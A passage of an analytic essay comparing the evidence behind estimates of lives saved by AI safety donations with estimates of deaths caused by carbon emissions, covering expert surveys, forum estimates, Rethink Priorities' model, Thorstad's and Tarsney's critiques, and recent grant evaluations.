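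These totals depend on humanity also surviving later dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from all causes this century at about 1 in 6. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity would last five more centuries on average, and at ten billion lives a century the future would contain 50 billion people. The $5,000 would then save 25 future lives instead of 50,000. The future would contain 10¹⁴ people only if the risk fell to about 1 in 10,000 per century once the present dangers had passed.

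The totals also treat the loss of a life that never begins as being as bad as an early death, which many philosophers dispute.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Greaves and MacAskill summarise expert judgement as a 1% to 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2018, in which the median estimate was 5%. A survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks had the same median. People who choose to work on catastrophes probably think they are more likely than other people do, so the AI researchers' answers are better evidence.

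In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, and subject experts put it at 6%. A commenter quotes these results in a discussion of a model by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes. The chance of extinction from AI alone can't be higher than these totals, though existential catastrophes also include outcomes that people survive.

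*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), by a forecaster who writes as NunoSempere, uses a range of 7% to 30% for all existential risks over roughly the next century. He posted it in July 2026 but wrote it some years earlier, so the range doesn't reflect the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The AI researchers' 5% doesn't either, because they answered before modern chatbots existed.

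In the invented example, $5,000 saves four present lives if the probability is 1%, and about 20 if it is 5%. The second judgement in the formula, the fraction of the risk that the money would remove, is at least as uncertain as the probability, and the surveys didn't cover it.

### Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI spending

Greaves and MacAskill use deliberately cautious inputs. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut that risk by at least a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points.

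At that rate, $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives on their smallest estimate of the future population, a million on their middle estimate and a trillion on their main one. For comparison, they calculate that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives, at about $4,000 per life.

Only the cost of bednets comes from measured results. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for estimates of what AI safety work achieves. Both AI inputs are their own judgements, though the surveys informed the first.

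If the calculation counts only people alive now, the same inputs give 0.008 lives per $100, or about $12,000 per life, which is three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. On these cautious inputs, AI safety therefore saves more lives per dollar than bednets only if the calculation includes future people. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% instead of 0.1%, AI safety would save the life of someone alive now for about $240.

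They make a similar estimate for NASA's search for large asteroids, which had cost $71 million by 2012. That cost is on record, and astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth. Using the smallest estimate of the future population, they calculate that the search saved 0.05 lives per $100. The figure for AI is 2,000 times as high and rests on weaker evidence. The asteroid estimate also requires guesses, though, about whether an impact would kill everyone and how much a warning would help.

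### How much people would pay to cut the risk

The Effective Altruism Forum is a website where donors and researchers debate how to do the most good. In a 2021 discussion there, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a user called Linch asked how much the effective altruism movement should pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points.

Linch was comfortable paying about $100 million and leaned against paying $1 billion. He started from one unnamed project that people had recently become willing to fund, worked out the price this implied, and adjusted it by feel. In 2022 he added that the numbers were "very not robust" and that the true cost was probably higher.

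Another user, Khorton, considered only the roughly seven billion people then alive. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 700,000 of them in expectation. Malaria charities would need $3.5 billion to save as many, at $5,000 each, so a donor should prefer AI safety only if it can achieve that cut in risk for less. This calculation is sound, but it gives only a break-even price, not an estimate of what the cut would actually cost.

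NunoSempere added future generations, discounted by 5% a year, which raised the break-even price to $70 billion. His formula multiplies Khorton's $3.5 billion by 20, the total weight of all future years after discounting. This counts everybody again each year, which would be right only if $5,000 were the price of one year of life rather than a whole life. If people live about 70 years, only a seventieth of the population is new each year, and adding only those people raises the price from $3.5 billion to about $4.5 billion.

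Other users tried to estimate what reducing existential risk actually costs. One guessed that if the movement lost $2 billion, the risk over the next century would rise from 10% to 10.13%, which implies $154 million per basis point. Another got $34 million to $340 million per basis point by assuming that a fund for reducing such risks does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as a global health fund. He warned that this was the wrong method. It can't show that AI safety does more good per dollar than malaria charities, because it assumes so.

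In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) asks what a whole society should pay. If avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average annual income. That could justify spending 5% of national income a year for twenty years, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% a year is justified without counting future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion.

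A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) objects that malaria charities save lives for about $5,000 each, 1/2,000 of Jones's $10 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The objection is right for a donor choosing between causes, but it doesn't apply to Jones's argument, which is about people paying for their own protection.

### What the field may have achieved so far

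NunoSempere also estimates what AI safety research has cost per basis point by dividing the field's total cost by the risk it has removed:

cost per basis point = people × yearly cost × years ÷ basis points removed

He assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked on AI safety for an average of 3 to 7 years, at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and that together they have cut existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduction, with a median of about $27 million.

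He bases the number of people on a 2022 count of 100 to 800 full-time workers, allowing for growth and related research, but he has no data behind the cut in risk. He thinks the effect is more than negligible and certainly below 5 percentage points, and settles on 2 as a reasonable upper limit. His figures also leave out any harm, although he thinks the field may have done some by drawing less careful people's attention to how powerful AI could become.

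The cost estimate from his simulation depends heavily on the choice of average. The mean cost is $94 billion per basis point of risk removed, because in a few simulated cases the field achieved almost nothing for its money. Expected benefit depends instead on the mean risk reduction per dollar. By that measure, $1 million reduces risk by 0.136 basis points, or about $7 million per basis point.

### Rethink Priorities' model

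Rethink Priorities built its model to compare global health, animal welfare and existential risk in one unit, equivalent to years of healthy life. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. For each combination, it also randomly selects whether the project works, fails or makes things worse. By default, the model counts benefits over the next thousand years.

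The placeholder settings for a large AI project give it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. In the remaining cases, it has a 70% chance of reducing the risk and a 30% chance of increasing it, and any harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. On average, the project therefore achieves 1.6% of what it would if it were certain to work. One of the developers advised users to take all the default assumptions "lightly", because the team had concentrated on building a general tool.

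The results become unstable when the model counts a long future. Suppose a project changes whether humanity survives in 1 of every 50,000 simulated cases. A run of 150,000 would contain about three such cases, perhaps two in which the project prevents extinction and one in which it causes extinction. If people would otherwise have filled a galaxy in that one case, the average benefit is hugely negative, and in the next run it may be hugely positive. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of cases.

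According to NunoSempere, the default settings imply that spending $8 billion to $20 billion would cut existential risk by 0.6%, ignoring the chance of harm. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. If the cut is 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. If it is 0.6% of the existing risk, each basis point costs much more.

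The table puts the estimates in the same units, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now. Linch's row shows prices he was at least willing to consider, so it isn't a direct estimate of what a donation achieves.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Present lives saved by $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, cautious inputs | $10 billion | 0.4 |
| Linch, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | 4 to 41 |
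| Rethink Priorities' defaults, if the cut is 60 basis points | $133 million to $333 million | 12 to 31 |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research so far | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 3 to 2,300 |
| Malaria charity | | 1 |

### Research years instead of lives

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that use quality-adjusted research years to measure programmes that draw people into AI safety research. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI systems from failing when someone tries to trick them. The models do not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

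The models multiply each participant's working time by weights for seniority, ability and the relevance of the research. A professor counts as ten scientists, and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden flaws planted in an AI system, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. The models also reduce the value of research by 20% for each year it is delayed. The benefit is the difference between expected research years with and without the programme.

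| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The costs and numbers of participants draw on events the Center had already run. The weights and the change in what people study afterwards are judgements. For the prize, the modellers assumed that 2% of the research done by scientists, professors and doctoral students would move to trojans. The yearly discount also matters a great deal. At 20%, one research year now is worth as much as six in eight years' time, but for somebody who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, it is worth only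 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time.

The social event does so well mainly because it costs only about $15 per person. That implies roughly 350 guests, each credited with about five months of extra research. This is hard to believe when compared with NunoSempere's estimate. The middle of his ranges implies that the whole field has done about 8,000 years of work. If one research year equals one ordinary year of work, a single social event achieved nearly 2% as much as the entire field.

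The models are more useful for comparing similar programmes, because errors in the weights the programmes share partly cancel out. To convert years of research into lives saved, a donor would still need to know how much each year reduces the risk.

### How growth in funding changes the next donation

*Field Building Analysis*, an online overview of the field, estimates that philanthropists spent $110 million to $130 million on AI safety in 2024. It also reports about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. At NunoSempere's cost per person, all 1,100 would cost $77 million to $165 million a year. This fits the spending estimate reasonably well, although AI companies and governments pay some of the workers.

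The number of people working on AI safety has grown by 21% to 30% a year since 2020. If philanthropic spending on it grew at the same rate after 2024, it would be between $160 million and $220 million in 2026. According to Greaves and MacAskill, the only major foundation focused on AI safety and policy was spending less than $30 million a year on it around 2020.

All the calculations so far assume that each dollar achieves as much as the last. Funders usually pay for the most promising work first, so later dollars should achieve less. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* suggests that each doubling of all the effort ever put into the field might remove 5% to 10% of the remaining risk. As a formula,

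R(S) = R₀ × (1 − k)^log₂(S / S₀)

R₀ is the risk when total spending is S₀, R(S) is the risk when it is S, and k is the fraction of the risk that each doubling of spending removes. The benefit of one more dollar is proportional to R(S)/S. The risk falls slowly, so when total spending doubles, the next dollar does about half as much good. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) uses the same rule of thumb, that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested.

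Suppose, for illustration, that the field has spent $1 billion in total, the remaining risk is 5%, and each doubling of total spending removes 5% of the remaining risk. The next $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, and each $5,000 of it would save about 100 people alive today. Each $5,000 would save about 49 people in the following doubling, which costs $2 billion, and about 23 in the one after that, which costs $4 billion.

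If total spending doubles every three years or so, waiting three years to give roughly halves the effect of a donation. That could change if better AI systems make later research more useful, or if faster progress in AI raises the risk. A field can also be limited by things other than money. One of the forum users who priced a basis point of risk reduction in 2021 put it at $1 billion, partly because he thought the movement had plenty of money and was more constrained in other ways.

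A donation's effect also depends on what other funders would have done without it. NunoSempere points out that one new billionaire could pay for all the plausible technical research. If a large foundation would have hired the same researcher a year later, a donation lets the work start a year earlier and frees the foundation's money for its next project.

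## Whether the AI safety estimates are as credible as the climate ones

Both estimates multiply the amount a person emits or donates by the effect of each tonne or dollar on other people. The climate estimate goes from tonnes emitted to degrees of warming to deaths, while the AI safety estimate goes from dollars donated to a change in the probability of catastrophe to lives saved.

| Step | Climate | AI safety |
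|---|---|---|
| What the person contributes | Tonnes of CO2; estimates for a lifetime differ by more than a factor of two | Dollars, which the donor can count |
| What one more unit changes | 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, likely range 0.27 to 0.63 | Guesses run from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷ off the probability of catastrophe per $1 million |
| How the change affects people | Death rates on hot and cold days, from 399 million records | No past catastrophe; expert judgements of its probability mostly run from 1% to 10% |
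| Direction of the effect | Warming kills more people overall, though fewer in some cold countries | Safety work may lower the risk or raise it |
| What happens over centuries | Judgement | Judgement |

A donor knows how much she gave, while an emitter has to estimate how much she emitted. But the effect of the donation is harder to check. Scientists can test the link between CO2 and temperature against past emissions and thermometer readings, but nobody can observe whether spending money has lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe.

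The lower of the two guesses in that row comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least 1%. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total, so he estimates that it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He made this estimate pessimistic on purpose and thinks it is far too low. For comparison, he cites a 2017 estimate that $100 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 10⁻⁷ per million dollars. That is five million times his own figure, and no measurement exists that could narrow the gap.

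*Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why a more careful calculation wouldn't help much. A risk estimate gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is correct. If a is the chance that the argument is sound, then

P(disaster) = a × P(disaster if sound) + (1 − a) × P(disaster if unsound)

and the calculation supplies only one of these terms. The paper suggests comparing a model with smaller and commoner disasters, and seeing whether independent models agree. Researchers can do both for heat deaths, since people die in every hot summer and several teams have modelled it. For AI, nobody knows how the frequency of small failures relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

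Cremer and Kemp (2021) judge in *Democratising Risk* that the methods for studying existential risk are "not yet fit for purpose". In the book version, they add that using simple models of separate threats and making decisions by expected value depart from best practice in climate science.

### What the climate estimate also lacks

The climate estimate depends less on climate science than this comparison suggests. Bressler's 2025 figure nearly triples if rising incomes don't protect people from heat, and there is little evidence that they do. The estimate also depends on future emissions, which depend on politics. Half of the deaths in his main estimate come after about 2125, and nobody knows what societies will be like then. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' political and economic forecasts became only somewhat better than chance within about five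 years. He knows of no data on forecasts more than a century ahead.

The evidence is weakest for the largest possible harms. Bressler's model leaves out famine, war and the collapse of states. Parncutt's estimate of a billion deaths is supposed to include them, but it is no better founded than the AI researchers' 5%. Anyone who thinks such disasters make up most of the expected harm from a tonne of emissions is relying on the same kind of judgement as a donor to AI safety.

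The climate estimate is partly based on measurements. Even without forecasts of wars or of the year 2300, it still includes the people who die when summers get slightly hotter. The AI estimate relies on unmeasured judgements for everything except the size of the donation.

### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the multiplication itself. He grants for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, then takes up Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and multiplying the two gives 10⁸, or 100 million.

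That 10⁻⁸ has to be a change in the cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in ten million centuries. Humanity has even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long only if the risk in each century is below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. So even this small cut in cumulative risk may require the risk per century to fall about 100,000-fold and stay there, which no present donor can arrange.

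A donor may be able to lower the risk in her own century. Thorstad's example comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction from biological causes. In one of their models that risk is up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ a century, so the spending would cut it by up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. They assume that, without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years, which is 10¹⁶ life-years. At the upper figure, the spending would save an expected 1.4 × 10¹⁰ life-years, at about $18 each.

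This ignores background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity first. If the total risk is r in every century, and each century contains 10¹² life-years, then cutting this century's risk by f gains

f × 10¹² / r

life-years. At r = 20%, the future is worth 5 × 10¹² life-years instead of 10¹⁶. The $250 billion saves seven million of them, and each costs about $36,000. At r = 1%, each costs about $1,800. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100.

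Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing the danger to humanity is less valuable if that danger is high, unless it will soon pass. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely therefore need some reason to expect a much safer world afterwards if they also place a high value on reducing the risk.

Defenders reply that they needn't be confident of this. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argues for averaging over all plausible models instead of choosing the likeliest one, since a small chance of a very long future can dominate the average. This is a good reply, but it doesn't always justify the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, and otherwise it stays at 20%. The expected future becomes about twenty times as long, and the biosecurity programme costs about $1,700 per life-year instead of $36,000. The chance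 would have to be about 18% to bring the cost down to $100. A tiny chance is enough only if it leads to an even larger future, such as one in which people settle across the galaxy.

Background risk weakens the AI estimates less. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, $1 billion cuts this century's risk by 10⁻⁵. Even at r = 20%, that gains 50 million life-years at $20 each, which is still less than the health charities' cost per life-year. The AI estimate remains lower because it assumes, without evidence, that a dollar removes about 1,800 times as much risk as in the biosecurity example.

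Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population, which demographers expect to peak this century and then decline. Geruso and Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With that population, Greaves and MacAskill's inputs give a cost of $3,300 to $5,000 per future life, before any allowance for background risk. Their own figure for bednets, about $4,000, falls within that range.

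### How long a benefit has to last

Tarsney asks how long a donor's success would go on making a difference. Something may later undo it. Humanity might survive AI and then die out in a war, or, had it died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, and humanity stays on Earth at about its present size, the benefit is roughly

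p × v / r

where p is the change in the probability of survival, v is the number of healthy years of life that humanity enjoys each year (he uses 6 billion), and 1/r is how many years the difference lasts on average.

He compares this with $1 million spent on health in poor countries, which he credits with 10,000 healthy years of life. At his pessimistic p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the donation to reduce existential risk yields 0.00012 healthy years per year, so its effect has to last about 83 million years to match the health spending. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, p is 10⁻⁸ and the effect has to last only about 170 years. A donor who is unsure what a dollar achieves is therefore also unsure how far ahead they have to predict its effects.

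If people settle other stars, the value at stake grows with time, and an average of about 7,400 years is enough even at the pessimistic p. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for reducing existential risk holds up if one simply maximises expected value. Suppose a donor thinks space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and, if it does, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a civilisation so stable that r is at most one in a million. Her $1 million is then expected to do at least 47 times as much good as the health spending. Nearly all of that expected good comes from a one-in-a-million scenario in which her money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of mattering.

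Tarsney shares this worry. A reviewer of his paper suggested that some of his other scenarios, such as vast computers built around stars, might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits the evidence doesn't settle the question. No single assumption changes the climate estimate this much. Counting only the first hundred years halves Bressler's figure, which leaves it roughly comparable to the other estimates.

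### High estimates and wide ranges

A donor who looks for the most effective project will tend to find one that somebody has overestimated. How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the true effects of projects typically differ by a factor of about three, the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best guess is then that a project that looks 100 times as good as the typical one is only about 2.5 times as good. If the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of less than two, it would be about 40 times as good. The same correction applies to campaigns for climate laws, whose effects are nearly as hard to measure, but much less to charities backed by randomised trials.

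Defenders answer that a wide range can still have a high average. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, by 0.0001 points or not at all. The average cut is about 0.0034 points, which is above the 0.0024 at which AI safety matches malaria charities, counting only people alive now. The arithmetic is correct, so uncertainty alone is not a good reason to dismiss the estimates. But almost the whole average comes from the most optimistic case, and the one-third probability given to that case is a judgment. The high end belongs in the average if the range is wide because true effects vary, but it should be discounted most heavily if the range is wide because people are guessing.

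A donor who refuses to estimate the effect of AI safety spending may still be making a judgement about it. If she wants to save as many present lives as she can and chooses bednets, she acts as if $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk by less than 0.0024 percentage points. She may have good grounds for that. Only a donor who gives extra weight to well-measured results for their own sake can choose bednets without making this judgement.

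### Work that might raise the risk

The average could also be negative. Research that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in money and users and may speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots. It is hard to say whether this lowered the risk on balance, because without it companies might have sold less controllable systems or might have sold fewer systems.

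Rethink Priorities' default settings include a chance of harm, but it only reduces the expected benefit by 39%. If harm were as likely as benefit and just as large, the expected benefit would be zero, and if harm had a 60% chance, each extra dollar would do harm on average. Thorstad's and Tarsney's corrections reduce the estimated benefit of a good donation. Doubt about whether the donation does good or harm is a more serious problem, because if the expected effect is negative, assuming a larger future makes the expected loss larger.

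Climate policy has similar cases, as the dispute over carbon capture credits shows. Bressler's range for a tonne of CO2 also extends below zero, because warming prevents some deaths from cold. But researchers have counted deaths from cold.

### Many small harms and one long shot

At Bressler's main rate, the lifetime emissions of a million average Americans cause about 170,000 expected deaths. If that rate is right and the damage comes from many separate events, the actual number will probably be close to 170,000, because chance mostly averages out.

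It doesn't average out for AI safety. If a million people each give $5,000, they raise $5 billion. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The donations would then cut it by 0.05 points and save four million present lives in expectation, but because they all go toward preventing the same event, there is a 99.95% chance that they save nobody. A million people who give the same amount to malaria charities save about a million lives, with hardly any chance of saving none.

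Some philosophers think people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. *Summary*, a forum digest of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives two historical thresholds. Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, and Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. In the invented example, one $5,000 donation has a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, so both men would ignore it. That chance is far above the threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion set by Bradley Monton, a modern defender of the idea. At Tarsney's pessimistic rate, the chance is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below even Monton's threshold.

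An average American's lifetime emissions have a 1 in 6 chance of killing someone, which is above every threshold. A single Sunday drive has a 1 in 500,000 chance, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. A small donation with a one in a million chance of deciding a climate law is also below both. Someone who rejects AI safety because its probabilities are too small must therefore also reject long-shot climate campaigns, and must judge her emissions over a lifetime instead of trip by trip.

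### Credit for a share of collective success

Kosonen answers that donors should consider what they can do together. She imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many cheap defences, each with a very low chance of working. Launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid, so nobody should refuse to launch one just because it probably won't make the difference. For AI safety, she uses the same cautious figure as Greaves and MacAskill, that $1 billion would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000.

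The comparison is too favorable to AI safety, because that $1 billion is far from almost certain to succeed. Its chance of success is 1 in 100,000, which is just above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. A commenter on *Summary* makes a deeper objection, that someone who judges acts by their results should compare the options she has. She can't choose what everybody else gives, so the whole group's chance of success isn't the outcome of any choice open to her.

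Crediting each donor with a share also requires deciding who belongs to the group. Tarsney treats $1 million as a share of all the work humanity could do in a thousand years, and gets 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Treating the same money as a share of Kosonen's $1 billion gives 10⁻⁸, half a million times as much. Nothing about the donation shows which group to use.

Even if people agree on the group, the share is an average, and a donor needs to know the marginal effect, which is how much an additional donation would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field's first $1 billion cut the risk by 1 percentage point and its second by 0.25 points. The average is then 0.625 points per billion, 2.5 times the effect of the second billion.

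Shares are better founded for emitters than for contributors to AI safety, because the group is everyone who emits, governments publish total emissions, and warming is nearly proportional to that total. None of this is true of AI safety, where shares depend on the same unmeasured response to spending as the marginal estimate, and also on an arbitrary division among contributors.

### What evaluations in 2025 and 2026 measure

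Researchers compared carbon credit projects with similar forests, kitchens and wind farms that had no credits, and found that most credits fail. Nobody has evaluated AI safety work in this way. In the forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anybody publishes estimates of how much a donation to a particular group reduces the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to give, replied that no such evaluator exists and that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour. He said the inputs would be made up and changing them would radically change the results, but he still thought donors should make more such estimates.

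Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years. Research topics in AI safety can go out of fashion faster than that. A staff member at Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, reported in April 2026 that it had published one analysis, of AI safety channels on YouTube, and had no others on the way. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes another analysis, which took about 20 hours. Its author expected to reach quite different conclusions after 100 hours.

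Funders do review their past grants, but they tend to measure something other than safety. *Regranting in 2026*, a post about Manifund's grants, counts one grant as a success with a roughly tenfold return because the organisation probably raised about $20 million from investors afterwards. That investment shows that investors liked the organisation, but it is weak evidence that the grant made anyone safer if safety work can also speed up AI development.

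The most systematic attempt is FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a case study by a company that sells automated forecasts. It covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open for funding in July 2026. For each, the company's system forecast whether an outsider would publicly act on the work by the end of 2028 with no donation, a partial one and a full one. For ControlAI, a campaign group that asks parliamentarians to sign its public statements, FutureSearch chose to forecast whether 250 members of the European Parliament and of G7 legislatures outside the United States would be listed as signatories by the deadline. The forecast is 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. The first $250,000 adds 15 points and the next $750,000 adds 16, so the forecast shows diminishing returns.

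These forecasts make the right comparison, between giving and not giving, and in 2029 people will be able to check how accurate they were overall. They won't be able to check the effect of any one donation, because each project will either get the money or not. The estimated chances of success without a donation are also uncertain. FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to a different AI system, which put ControlAI's chance at 55% instead of 39%, and another group's at 28% instead of 11%. In two of the three cases, then, the systems disagreed by more than the 13 points that full funding is forecast to add for the median proposal.

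FutureSearch also says that uptake isn't the same as impact. A donor would still have to judge how much 250 signatures reduce the risk of catastrophe, which none of these evaluations measures.
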